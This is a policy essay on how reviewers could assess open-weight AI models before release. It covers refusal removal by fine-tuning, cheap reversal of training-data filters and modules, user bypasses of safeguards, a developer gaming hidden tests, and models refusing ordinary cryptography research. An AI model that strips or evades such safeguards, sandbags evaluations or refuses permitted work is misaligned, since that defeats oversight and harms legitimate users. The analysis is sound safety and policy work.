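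The 1971 entries that Nestor quotes probably wouldn't have helped an enemy, because knowing that the Pentagon is interested in inflatable boats doesn't help anyone build a better one. The entries are also too broad to have helped inventors much, and Nestor doubts that somebody with a new raft in the 1970s would have expected a security review. Today's patent application form is no better, because it refers applicants to a regulation that doesn't explain what counts as a threat.

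Britain's 2008 list is public, and the British patent office still screens applications against a list the government supplies. This is modest evidence that a government can publish the broad subjects it screens for and keep screening. But someone may have used the list to disguise a sensitive application, or the government may have left the most revealing subjects off it.

Secrecy also makes it easier for officials to widen the criteria unnoticed. In 2012 the US patent office asked for comments on whether to withhold patents whose publication might harm economic security. The law still refers only to national security. People could object to the idea because the office had asked in public, but if officials had added economic subjects to a classified list, inventors might never have known.

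The broad subjects of an AI review are already public, since governments and companies constantly discuss cyberattacks and biological weapons. The test questions are more sensitive, because a developer who had them could train a model to do badly on them, and detailed questions about pathogens might help an attacker. The June order keeps both the test and the process for setting its threshold classified. It lets developers ask whether a model still under development would be covered, but this helps those with contacts in Washington. It would be better to publish the hazardous fields, the type of ability that matters in each, the comparison a reviewer will make and the time allowed, and keep only the questions secret. A developer could then plan for a review before spending money on training.

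### An invented model

Suppose that an American developer wants to publish the weights of a new model. The model is five months ahead of the best open model at cyberattacks, but no better than existing open models in biology. Some closed models are more capable in both fields.

| Rule | Would it bring the invented model to a reviewer before release? |
|---|---|
| Patent secrecy | Only if the developer also applied for a patent |
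| August 2026 review, as reported | No, because the developer plans to publish the weights |
| The same review without the exemption | Only if the model reached the classified cyber threshold, and the developer agreed |
| California and New York laws | No. Above 10²⁶ operations the developer owes a public report, but nobody has to review it first |
| EU AI Act | Not for approval. Above 10²⁵ operations the developer must test the model and notify the Commission |
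| MONITOR Act | Yes, if the model counted as advanced |
| A list of subjects | Yes, along with almost every other general-purpose model |
| Comparison with the best open model | Yes, for its cyber ability |

Ending the exemption might not be enough to get this hypothetical model reviewed. If reviewers look only for state-of-the-art cyber ability, as Xinhua described, they could pass over it because closed models are better. But developers set the terms for using closed models, while anyone who downloaded this one would have a stronger hacking tool than any they could already run without supervision. The threshold for open-weight models should therefore depend on what people can already download. By that standard, reviewers would test this model's cyber ability thoroughly and would need to check its biology ability only briefly.

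## Testing whether open release adds danger

A reviewer needs to estimate a model's added risk, which is the danger its release would add beyond what people could already do without it. Policy papers often call this marginal risk. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines a closely related quantity, the advantage a determined user gains from a model over existing documents, search engines and ordinary software.

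Leading developers promise to watch for this kind of help, but the terms they use don't specify how much is too much. OpenAI looks for "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create biological threats, and Anthropic looks for models that "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction. The think tank CFG found large differences in safety practice between developers and between countries, and no commonly adopted standards.

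### What to compare a model with

A reviewer could compare a new model with existing open models, closed services or an ordinary internet search, and the choice can reverse the conclusion about whether releasing it adds danger. The hypothetical model from the previous section is five months ahead of the best open model at cyberattacks and equal to it in biology, while some closed models are better at both.

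| Comparison | Added cyber risk of the invented model | Added biological risk |
|---|---|---|
| Existing open models | Five months' worth of progress | Little or none |
| Closed services | None, if one ignores their safeguards | None, on the same condition |
| Internet search | Probably a great deal | Probably some |

Comparing a model with internet search measures the total effect of AI on what someone can do. This made sense for the first capable models, but it is a poor guide to what a single later release adds, because it counts help that people can already get from older models.

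Comparing an open release with closed services makes the release look safer than it is, because the comparison leaves out the safeguards that only a closed service can enforce. The comparison becomes more misleading as those safeguards improve.

Existing open models are the best comparison for a decision about one release, since nobody can take them away from attackers. But when many developers use this comparison in turn, small increases in risk can add up. If ten developers each published a model 5% more dangerous than the previous one (an invented figure), every reviewer could call the added risk small, yet the tenth model would be 63% more dangerous than the model the first was compared with. OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warn of this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and recommend considering absolute risk too.

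A reviewer therefore needs a fixed ceiling on hazardous capabilities as well as a comparison. The ceiling is most useful when the first open model is about to cross it. Once several open models have crossed it, withholding another equally capable model protects very few people.

### Why reviewers must test an altered model

Developers of open models have often estimated danger by reporting how frequently a model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that the refusal rate describes only the version the developer releases, and an attacker doesn't have to use that version.

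Their own model, gpt-oss, shows how large the difference can be. It scored zero on a set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer them, so the score didn't measure its capability. After the researchers altered it, it scored above their estimate for human experts.

A misuser might remove the model's refusals and also train it further in a hazardous field. Reviewers should therefore test at least two altered versions, one that no longer refuses and one that they have made as capable as they can in that field.

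Testers also have to decide how capable an attacker to assume. Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. That seems about right for a worst case, because a weaker attacker would make the test too lenient, and a group that could build its own model wouldn't need a released one.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

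The researchers modified gpt-oss to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They compared it with three open models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" danger level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, so the comparison with o3 was also a rough test of absolute risk.

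In biology, the altered model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's tests, by one point. It was generally stronger than the open models, though usually not by much. In outside tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The alterations made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly or stopping too soon. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the attacks on simulated networks without hints.

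OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to biological risk but didn't substantially advance what models could do, and this contributed to its decision to publish. The researchers compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with rival open models they hadn't altered. This weakness in the study makes the conclusion more convincing, because an attacker could have improved the rival models too.

Other weaknesses make the study less convincing. The researchers had fairly little specialised training data and used simple tools, so a resourceful attacker might have got more out of the model. Most of the test questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although SecureBio's involvement helps a little. The design is still worth copying for other reviewers, though the cyber results are far out of date.

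### How developers and governments tested open models in 2026

Thinking Machines tested its Inkling models with a similar design. It combined its own tests with tests by four outside organisations. One of these, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company also tested versions it had altered to comply with harmful requests. It found no material added risk compared with existing open models.

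The company also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make existing dangers easier to exploit. This is a useful addition, because Wallace and colleagues had used test scores alone, and a model could add risk without being more capable if it were much cheaper or easier to run. However, the company's account gives its conclusions but not the scores, so readers can't tell how close the decision was.

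Government evaluators often had to test models after their release. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and the American evaluators finished testing it on 8 July. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model from February. The findings were valuable to defenders but came too late to affect the release.

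UK AISI picks open models that seem likely to lead in cyber ability. It gives them short tasks at four levels of difficulty, each testing a specific skill, and then has them attempt much longer attacks on simulated networks. The long attacks matter because a model may be good at each step yet unable to plan and carry out the whole sequence.

The evaluators tested Kimi K3 at a better time, before its weights were public. Moonshot offered the model as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two governments' institutes tested it together and published their results on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The trade publication TechInformed reported that the model had completed a simulated network attack and that its safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting offensive operations. Moonshot still published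 the weights, which neither institute had the power to prevent.

Testing of a recent closed model shows what reviewers can do with better access. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave the testers several versions of the model on 26 October, including one without biological safeguards. The testers delivered their first findings in four days. During testing, they found that one version rarely refused a set of dangerous requests, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version. They delivered their final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

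That correction would help little in an open model, since users could undo it. But the whole exercise took only 18 days, which suggests that a 30-day notice period before publication would be long enough for this kind of testing.

### Whether models help novices with biology

These tests mostly measure models, but the danger depends on what people can do with those models. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of questions or tasks, which shows how well it performs under test conditions. In a controlled trial, researchers randomly give some people a model and others only the internet, then compare how much each group gets done.

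The two methods gave very different impressions of 2025 models. METR (2026) notes that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the most realistic published trial, found that similar models gave novices no clear benefit in a laboratory.

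That trial lasted eight weeks and involved 153 people with little laboratory experience. They attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

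With only nine successes, the trial can't rule out a large effect. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it more than two and a half times. Less demanding measures favoured AI. The AI group got further at 21 of 22 stages, and 69% of its members succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though the margin of error included no effect.

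Novices gained much more from AI when the work was done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people difficult biology problems and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't using the models as well as they could have.

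About 90% of participants in that study said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The closed services of 2025 therefore blocked less than their developers wanted, which makes them a somewhat more relevant comparison for open models.

Lack of laboratory practice may explain part of the gap between the two trials, but bad advice also contributed, according to Rodriguez, Mak and Admans in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis from November 2026. They read participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, the original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but only 29 had used a combination and method that could work. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

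The other participants might have done worse than 41% even with good advice, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Still, the reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the novices, so a trial with current models could well find a larger benefit. Jia, Bostock and Mak warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying on inexperience for protection, because they think the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

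Even a large benefit for novices wouldn't increase the danger proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold effect in a repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

Trials with novices also leave out some of the more dangerous users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that an organised group can turn information into action more easily than a lone amateur because it can pool skills and equipment. A state laboratory may gain less in percentage terms because it is already capable, but even a small improvement could matter more. Reviewers should estimate the effect on each kind of user separately.

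### Whether models help attackers with hacking

The evidence on cyberattacks changed within a few months. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues ran a randomised trial for UK AISI, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026). They gave 157 people three hacking challenges, each a complete attack chain, and let half the participants use AI.

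AI made little clear difference. On the easiest challenge, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technically skilled people, but the estimates were generally too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Almost nobody completed the harder challenges, with or without AI. Half of those who had AI met refusals, which slowed many of them down. An open model without safeguards wouldn't have caused those delays.

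Some of the same researchers then gave the challenges to AI agents, which can operate a computer themselves instead of just advising a person. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the agents of April 2026 solved each challenge in less than an hour, for a total cost of under $20. The person in charge needed no real knowledge of hacking and only had to deal with the occasional stuck program.

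One of the models they used was Opus 4.6, which CAISI considered similar in cyber ability to GLM-5.2. CAISI didn't use the same challenges, so GLM-5.2 might not have solved all of them. But by June, anyone could probably download a model with roughly this level of skill.

The challenges had no defenders trying to detect and stop the attack, so solving them doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-run bank. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders to future tests. But they think it reasonable to assume that novices can now, or will soon, break into many systems whose owners haven't installed the latest security updates.

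A high benchmark score is better evidence of danger in hacking than in biology, where somebody must still do the laboratory work, so a high score in biology is only a reason to investigate further. In both fields, a low score from a skillfully modified model is a decent reason to clear it for release.

Reviewers can't run a full trial for every release. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released better models. It makes more sense to run trials regularly on the strongest models available and use the results to interpret the other models' benchmark scores.

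### Why a flagged model needs a second review

Even an accurate test produces many false alarms if dangerous models are rare. In an invented example, a reviewer screens 200 models, 4 of them dangerous. The test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Other models | 9.8 | 186.2 | 196 |
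| Total | 13.4 | 186.6 | 200 |

On average, the test flags 13.4 models, of which 3.6 (27%) are dangerous. If the reviewer blocked every flagged model, they would block nearly three harmless models for each dangerous one. But among the models that pass, only about one in 470 is dangerous.

A flagged model should therefore get a prompt second review, and its weights should be held back until that review is finished. This needn't take much work, because the second team has only 13 models to examine instead of 200. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated to the first test's, about 87% of the models that fail both will be dangerous.

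The second team gets this benefit only if it uses a different kind of test, because repeating the same questions will probably repeat the same mistakes. For example, if a model was flagged for its answers about computer security, the second team could have it attempt attacks on a defended network.

A second review also creates another chance to mistakenly clear a dangerous model. In the example, the share of dangerous models cleared rises from 10% to 19%. That might be tolerable for a tool that helps with petty fraud, but not for one that could help start a pandemic. For the worst hazards, the second team should need strong evidence to overrule a flag.

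The calculation will change as open models improve. If 40 of the 200 models were dangerous, 82% of the flagged models would be dangerous, and a single flag would deserve much more weight.

Wartime secrecy orders offer a rough parallel. According to Gross, the War Production Board, one of the reviewing agencies, re-reviewed in 1944 the 1,700 applications it had recommended for secrecy, and by September 1945 the government had lifted nearly all of those orders. The war was going much better by then, so the first decisions weren't necessarily wrong. But other agencies re-reviewed much less, and an official in 1945 described a natural tendency to "play it safe" by leaving orders in place.

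### Counting the benefits of release

The wartime reviewer's two questions were whether an invention was relevant to the war and whether the enemy could use it. Both concerned only danger, not what the enemy already had or what the public would lose through secrecy.

Under the wartime system, reviewers considered the enemy's existing technology only after an order was in place. They could lift the order if they found that the enemy had something comparable, and getting the other agencies to agree took two to six months. Reviewers of model weights should check early on whether an equivalent model is already widely available, because a developer shouldn't have to wait months to find out.

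A test that also counts benefits can be written as a simple comparison. Let *B* be the benefit of publishing the weights now instead of offering a more limited form of access. Let *p* be the amount by which publication raises the probability of a serious harm, and *H* the size of that harm. Publication is worthwhile if

*B* > *p* × *H*.

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but comparing them is still useful because it applies the same standard to both sides. If the reviewer counts only the danger that a release adds, the developer should count only the added benefit. A model that merely matches existing open ones adds little danger, but also little benefit beyond things like lower cost or better support for a neglected language.

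The same evidence can justify different decisions in different fields. A pandemic could kill so many people that even a tiny increase in its probability might outweigh large benefits. Most cyberattacks do less damage, and the victims can usually recover, so a reviewer can accept a larger increase in their probability.

The evaluators who test a model for danger are not well equipped to estimate *B*, because a hacking test doesn't measure the gains in research, competition and privacy that NTIA lists among the benefits of open weights. The reviewer should therefore ask the developer and people who intend to use the weights for evidence of the benefits, and for reasons why a service or an older model wouldn't be enough.

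### A verdict on the invented model

For the hypothetical model, the reviewer would first obtain a copy and alter it in both fields. A short set of biology tests should be enough, provided the reviewer has altered the best existing open models in the same way. If the new model does no better than those models, its biology ability is no reason to delay releasing the weights.

The reviewer needs to assess the altered model's cyber ability more closely, because "five months ahead" isn't enough to tell what new attacks it would make possible. In April 2026, agents took less than an hour to solve hacking challenges that had defeated nearly everyone using the chatbots of August 2025. Five months of progress might include a jump like that, or might only make the same attacks slightly faster. The reviewer should list the attacks that the altered model can complete and the best open models can't,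 and have a second team check the list on defended networks.

If the second team confirms that the model can break into typical small-company networks that have so far resisted every open model, the reviewer should advise against publishing the weights for now, even if the model poses no other danger. Publishing them would give this ability to people whom nobody can monitor, while most of the benefits would be available from a service or from open models five months older. If the team finds only that the model carries out familiar attacks a little faster, the reviewer should probably let the developer publish.

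## Choosing how much to withhold

A reviewer who advises against publishing a model's weights must also decide what the developer can release instead. The patent office faces the same choice with inventions, and its three types of secrecy order range from export limits to a near-total ban on disclosure. For a model, the options range from publishing everything to keeping its existence secret. In between, a developer can publish a version without the hazardous capability, widen access in steps, serve only approved users, or announce a discovery but withhold the method.

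Full release satisfies every demand for openness but gives no protection. Total secrecy keeps the hazardous capabilities from everyone except the developer's staff and anyone who steals the model, but it prevents defenders from preparing and outsiders from checking the developer's claims. Few models are harmless enough for full release, or dangerous enough for total secrecy, to be the obvious choice.

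### Removing the hazard and publishing the rest

A patent applicant can sometimes escape a secrecy order by deleting the sensitive passages. A model developer could similarly try to remove the dangerous knowledge from a model and publish what remains. If this worked reliably, open release would be much less contentious, because the public would get a useful model that gave no help to people seeking to misuse it.

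Removing knowledge from a finished model works badly. "Unlearning" methods make a model do poorly on a chosen subject, but a few hundred steps of fine-tuning usually bring the knowledge back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried leaving the dangerous material out of the training data instead.

The researchers used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on weapons-related biology, then searched the training data for those terms. More than 91% of documents passed this check and went straight into training. In the strict version of the filter, the researchers removed all the others, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to recover harmless documents for the final phase of training. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

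The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. On one form of their biology test, the filtered models did no better than guessing, but on unrelated subjects they did about as well as the unfiltered ones. These models were small (Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights), but a large developer could easily afford to filter its training data.

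### How much retraining undoes a filter

Someone who downloads a filtered model can train it on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested this and found that their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 305 million tokens (word fragments), more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing. Their figure assumes that the attacker already has suitable text to train on, which may be harder to obtain. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection of fairly harmless documents that, together with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to produce. A collection of truly dangerous documents would probably be harder to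 assemble. Filtering may therefore stop a lone amateur, but a state laboratory could write the missing text itself.

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering where the missing data is easy to get. They used protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text and can predict how a mutation will affect a protein. They trained these models, with up to 3 billion weights, on data that left out viral proteins. The largest model became noticeably worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but almost all of the decline they could measure with confidence was in one family, the retroviruses. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored the lost performance for at most about $80.

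Filtering viral sequences out of the training data gives open biology models little lasting protection, because many of those sequences are in public databases. The developers of two well-known models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, chose this safeguard. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) warned that attackers might recover hazardous abilities through fine-tuning, or find traces of them inside the filtered model.

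In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) improved on earlier filters by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents filtered, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Token filtering also did less damage to biology, the related subject they wanted to keep.

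*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went beyond filtering by using some of the removed documents to push the model away from medicine throughout its training. In a model with 1 billion weights, undoing this took twenty times as much retraining as undoing filtering alone, but that was still only about 2 million tokens, roughly the length of twenty novels. *DETER* measures recovery differently from *Deep Ignorance*, so their token counts aren't directly comparable.

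OpenAI's experience isn't very reassuring either. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), the company screened hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data for its open model gpt-oss. Yet the altered version that OpenAI tested still scored higher on biological threats than the company's estimate for human experts. O'Brien and colleagues complain that developers don't explain precisely what they filter or how they check the result. A reviewer should ask for both explanations before giving a developer credit for filtering.

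### When the user supplies the missing knowledge

A model that was not trained on a subject can still understand a document about it. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, then asked the questions with and without the relevant summary. Their filtered models did well when given the summary, so the filter had removed facts but not the ability to use them.

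Adding a second safeguard, called circuit breaking, gave some further protection. Researchers train the model so that its internal activity becomes scrambled when it deals with a harmful subject. Models with this safeguard had trouble answering even when given the summary. However, fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly disabled it, and no combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents.

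O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This is a fair point when one summary answers the question, but it is less convincing for an AI agent that can search hundreds of papers, compare their methods and explain them to a novice. Filtering therefore protects best against hazards where the crucial knowledge is hard to find. A reviewer should test a filtered model with a search tool and a folder of relevant papers.

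### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

A filter produces one model with a fixed set of abilities. A developer who wanted to publish a harmless version and offer a complete version to vaccine researchers would have to train two models, which is extremely expensive at the largest scale. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that produces both versions from one training run. They developed it at the company AE Studio with Anthropic.

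One method adds a small group of extra artificial neurons, called a module, to every layer of the model for each hazardous subject. When the model trains on ordinary text, its shared part learns as usual. When it trains on virology, the shared part and the virology module predict the text together. The training program always adjusts the module but adjusts the shared part only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Most of the virology knowledge ends up in the module, which the developer can delete before publishing the weights.

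The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module left the model about as weak in that subject as if it had never been trained on it. Since the developer can keep or delete each of the four modules, one training run gives sixteen possible versions.

GRAM also did better than filtering when half the training data had no labels, which is closer to real conditions. After deletion, the modular model did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model did as well as one 85% of the way through. Both models still had substantial ability on those subjects, partly because general knowledge of language helps a model predict text on any subject.

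The modular models resisted retraining about as well as filtered ones, but Roland and colleagues retrained them on only about half a million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues had used roughly 600 times as much. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more data to recover some of the ability. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an earlier method of the same kind, which also took as many steps to undo as strict filtering. A model without its virology module could probably still use a virology paper that a user supplied, since deleting the module doesn't affect its general reading ability.

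Both approaches become more effective as models grow, at least relative to an ordinary model of the same size. But Roland and colleagues caution that larger models are still better than smaller ones at the subjects the developer has removed. A model's absolute ability matters more in deciding whether to publish it than how far it trails a hypothetical unfiltered version.

Nobody has tried GRAM on a leading model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company hasn't used it in any Claude model and may never do so. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

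Hacking is probably harder to withhold than dangerous biology. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biology depends on particular experimental results, which a model has to learn from particular documents. Hacking depends more on ordinary programming skill, and a developer who removed everything relevant might end up with a model that couldn't program. Roland and colleagues separated cybersecurity papers from the rest of the data, but a model that predicts those papers badly might still be able to break into a network.

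### Widening access in stages

A developer that can't remove a hazardous capability can still delay or restrict access to it. Thinking Machines plans to offer its model as a service to a limited group first, then to the public under monitoring. Some customers can also fine-tune the model on the company's computers. The company would publish the weights last, if at all.

Each stage is useful in itself. Defenders with early access to the model can repair their systems before attackers get it. Defenders who can also fine-tune the model can build new defences with it. The winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. Monitored public use then lets the developer learn how people try to misuse the model while the developer can still stop them.

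The main drawback for users is waiting. A slow process can also fail defenders, because what they learn from one model may be out of date by the time the next arrives. A more serious weakness is that Thinking Machines hasn't yet explained what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, what would make it pause, or how it would measure defenders' readiness. It has promised a more detailed framework. Without one, a company that needs revenue could treat almost any result as permission to continue. A reviewer could reduce this problem by making the developer write down the conditions for each stage before the first one begins.

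The Inkling models are weak evidence of whether the plan works, because Thinking Machines cleared them for release and never had to hold one back. The first real test will come when the company wants to publish a model that it probably should withhold.

CFG suggests two more steps between offering a model as a service and publishing it in full. A sandbox lets researchers experiment with the model on somebody else's computers without being able to copy the weights. A verified-access programme lets approved researchers download the weights, much as approved scientists can obtain data from the medical database UK Biobank. Both cost money to run. CFG also accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release, which would leave most of the world without them.

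Verified downloads let researchers do nearly everything with a model that they could do with public weights, but a single leak makes the weights public. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later.

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with a hundred. For a truly hazardous model, access through a sandbox is much better than downloads, and any downloads should go to a handful of institutions that can guard the weights.

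### Serving only approved users

Gated access can also be a lasting arrangement. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anybody can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI had announced a similar plan in September. It would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

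This arrangement protects against casual misuse while giving the public most of the model's benefits. A security company can use the full hacking ability to look for flaws, and an accountant who uses Fable will probably never notice that anything is missing.

Gating access mainly disadvantages legitimate users whom the developer doesn't recognise and people who need privacy or permanent availability. Applicants have to reveal what they are working on. Gating can also fail if someone uses prompts to bypass Fable's safeguards, lies on an application for Mythos or steals the weights.

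Anthropic couldn't simply publish Fable's weights, because anyone who stripped out the safeguards would have something very close to Mythos. A model with a deleted module would be different, because the published file wouldn't contain the module. If modular training ever works on large models, a developer could publish the reduced version and offer controlled access to the complete one.

Users of a gated service also depend on rules that can change without warning. Grubbs (2026) reports in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that in December 2026, leading models refused to assist some of his fellow academic cryptographers with ordinary research that the same models would readily have helped with a few weeks earlier. While he was writing, Anthropic announced sweeping new restrictions on the use of its models for cryptography.

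### Announcing a finding without the method

Those restrictions followed an unusual disclosure. On 2 December, the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and reported them to the US government, which they also consulted about what to disclose.

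The companies are withholding their methods, the exact dates of their discoveries, and the names of the affected algorithms. They said the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards. But they also moved the deadline for replacing their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, which probably showed how seriously they took the problem more clearly than their reassurances did.

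An announcement like this gives organisations a reason to replace vulnerable systems without telling attackers how to exploit them. But the public has to trust people who can't show their evidence. The Record reported in December 2026 that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, had confirmed the discovery was genuine. Everyone else had to rely on statements from the agencies and companies.

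Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, reports that nobody involved would say whether the flaws only weakened the affected standards or broke them completely. This vagueness led to rumours that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Many people also had to distinguish this finding from Anthropic's recently published papers on theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms.

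Much of the speculation came before the companies issued their statement on 5 December. They could probably have said earlier that there was no immediate threat, since attackers would have learned almost nothing from it. Whether to name the algorithms is a harder decision, because naming them would help defenders choose which systems to replace first but would also show attackers where to look.

Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery differently. In July 2026 it published an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, which computers use to check who sent a message. Claude Mythos Preview completed the research in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) noted that the attack affected no system in use.

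Publication let outsiders check the result. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that an attack like the one on HAWK is extremely easy to check, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the secret keys. HAWK's designers withdrew their proposal the next day, PostQuantum.com reported in September 2026. In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), Green also said the timing was ideal, because the world is now choosing new algorithms and should have more confidence in those that survive public attack.

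Anthropic's decisions to publish one method and withhold the other are consistent. Nobody relied on HAWK, so publishing the attack endangered no one and stopped people from adopting a weak standard. The December weaknesses affect cryptography that is already in use and will take years to replace. The best reason to withhold a method is to give people time to protect themselves, and that reason no longer applies once they have.

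Withholding a method achieves little if anyone can download the model that found it, since another user could use the model to find the method again. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore tightened security around their strongest models and began adding safeguards to stop their models from developing new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Grubbs thinks such safeguards could be a catastrophe for public research. He fears they will give the NSA the control over academic cryptography that it has sought at various times in the past half-century. He cites a Financial Times report that the agency had asked leading AI companies to pause their cryptographic work and leave the rest to small teams that cooperate with it. The companies opposed slowing legitimate research, arguing that adversaries would make similar discoveries anyway. Keeping one dangerous method secret is easier to justify than closing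 a whole subject to outsiders, who may be the most likely to find and report the next flaw.

### Matching the limit to the hazard

The right option depends on what kind of hazard a model poses and how good the evidence is. In the table, a "concern" means one test has flagged the model, and "confirmed" means a second review using a different kind of test has reached the same result.

| Hazard | Little added risk | Concern | Confirmed |
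|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised knowledge that is hard to find, such as unpublished details of making a pathogen | Publish the weights | Hold the weights and offer a service with safeguards | Publish only a version trained without the knowledge, if it passes tests with retraining and supplied documents. Offer the full version to approved laboratories |
| Specialised ability that public data can restore, such as designing viral proteins | Publish the weights | Hold the weights and let researchers use a sandbox | Keep the model behind a gate, because a filter is too cheap to undo |
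| General skill, such as hacking | Publish the weights | Hold the weights and give defenders early access | Release in stages, with the strongest abilities for approved users only |
| A single discovery, such as a flaw in a cipher | Publish the method if nobody relies on the affected system | Ask outside experts to check it privately | Tell those who can fix it, announce how serious it is and withhold the method until users are protected |

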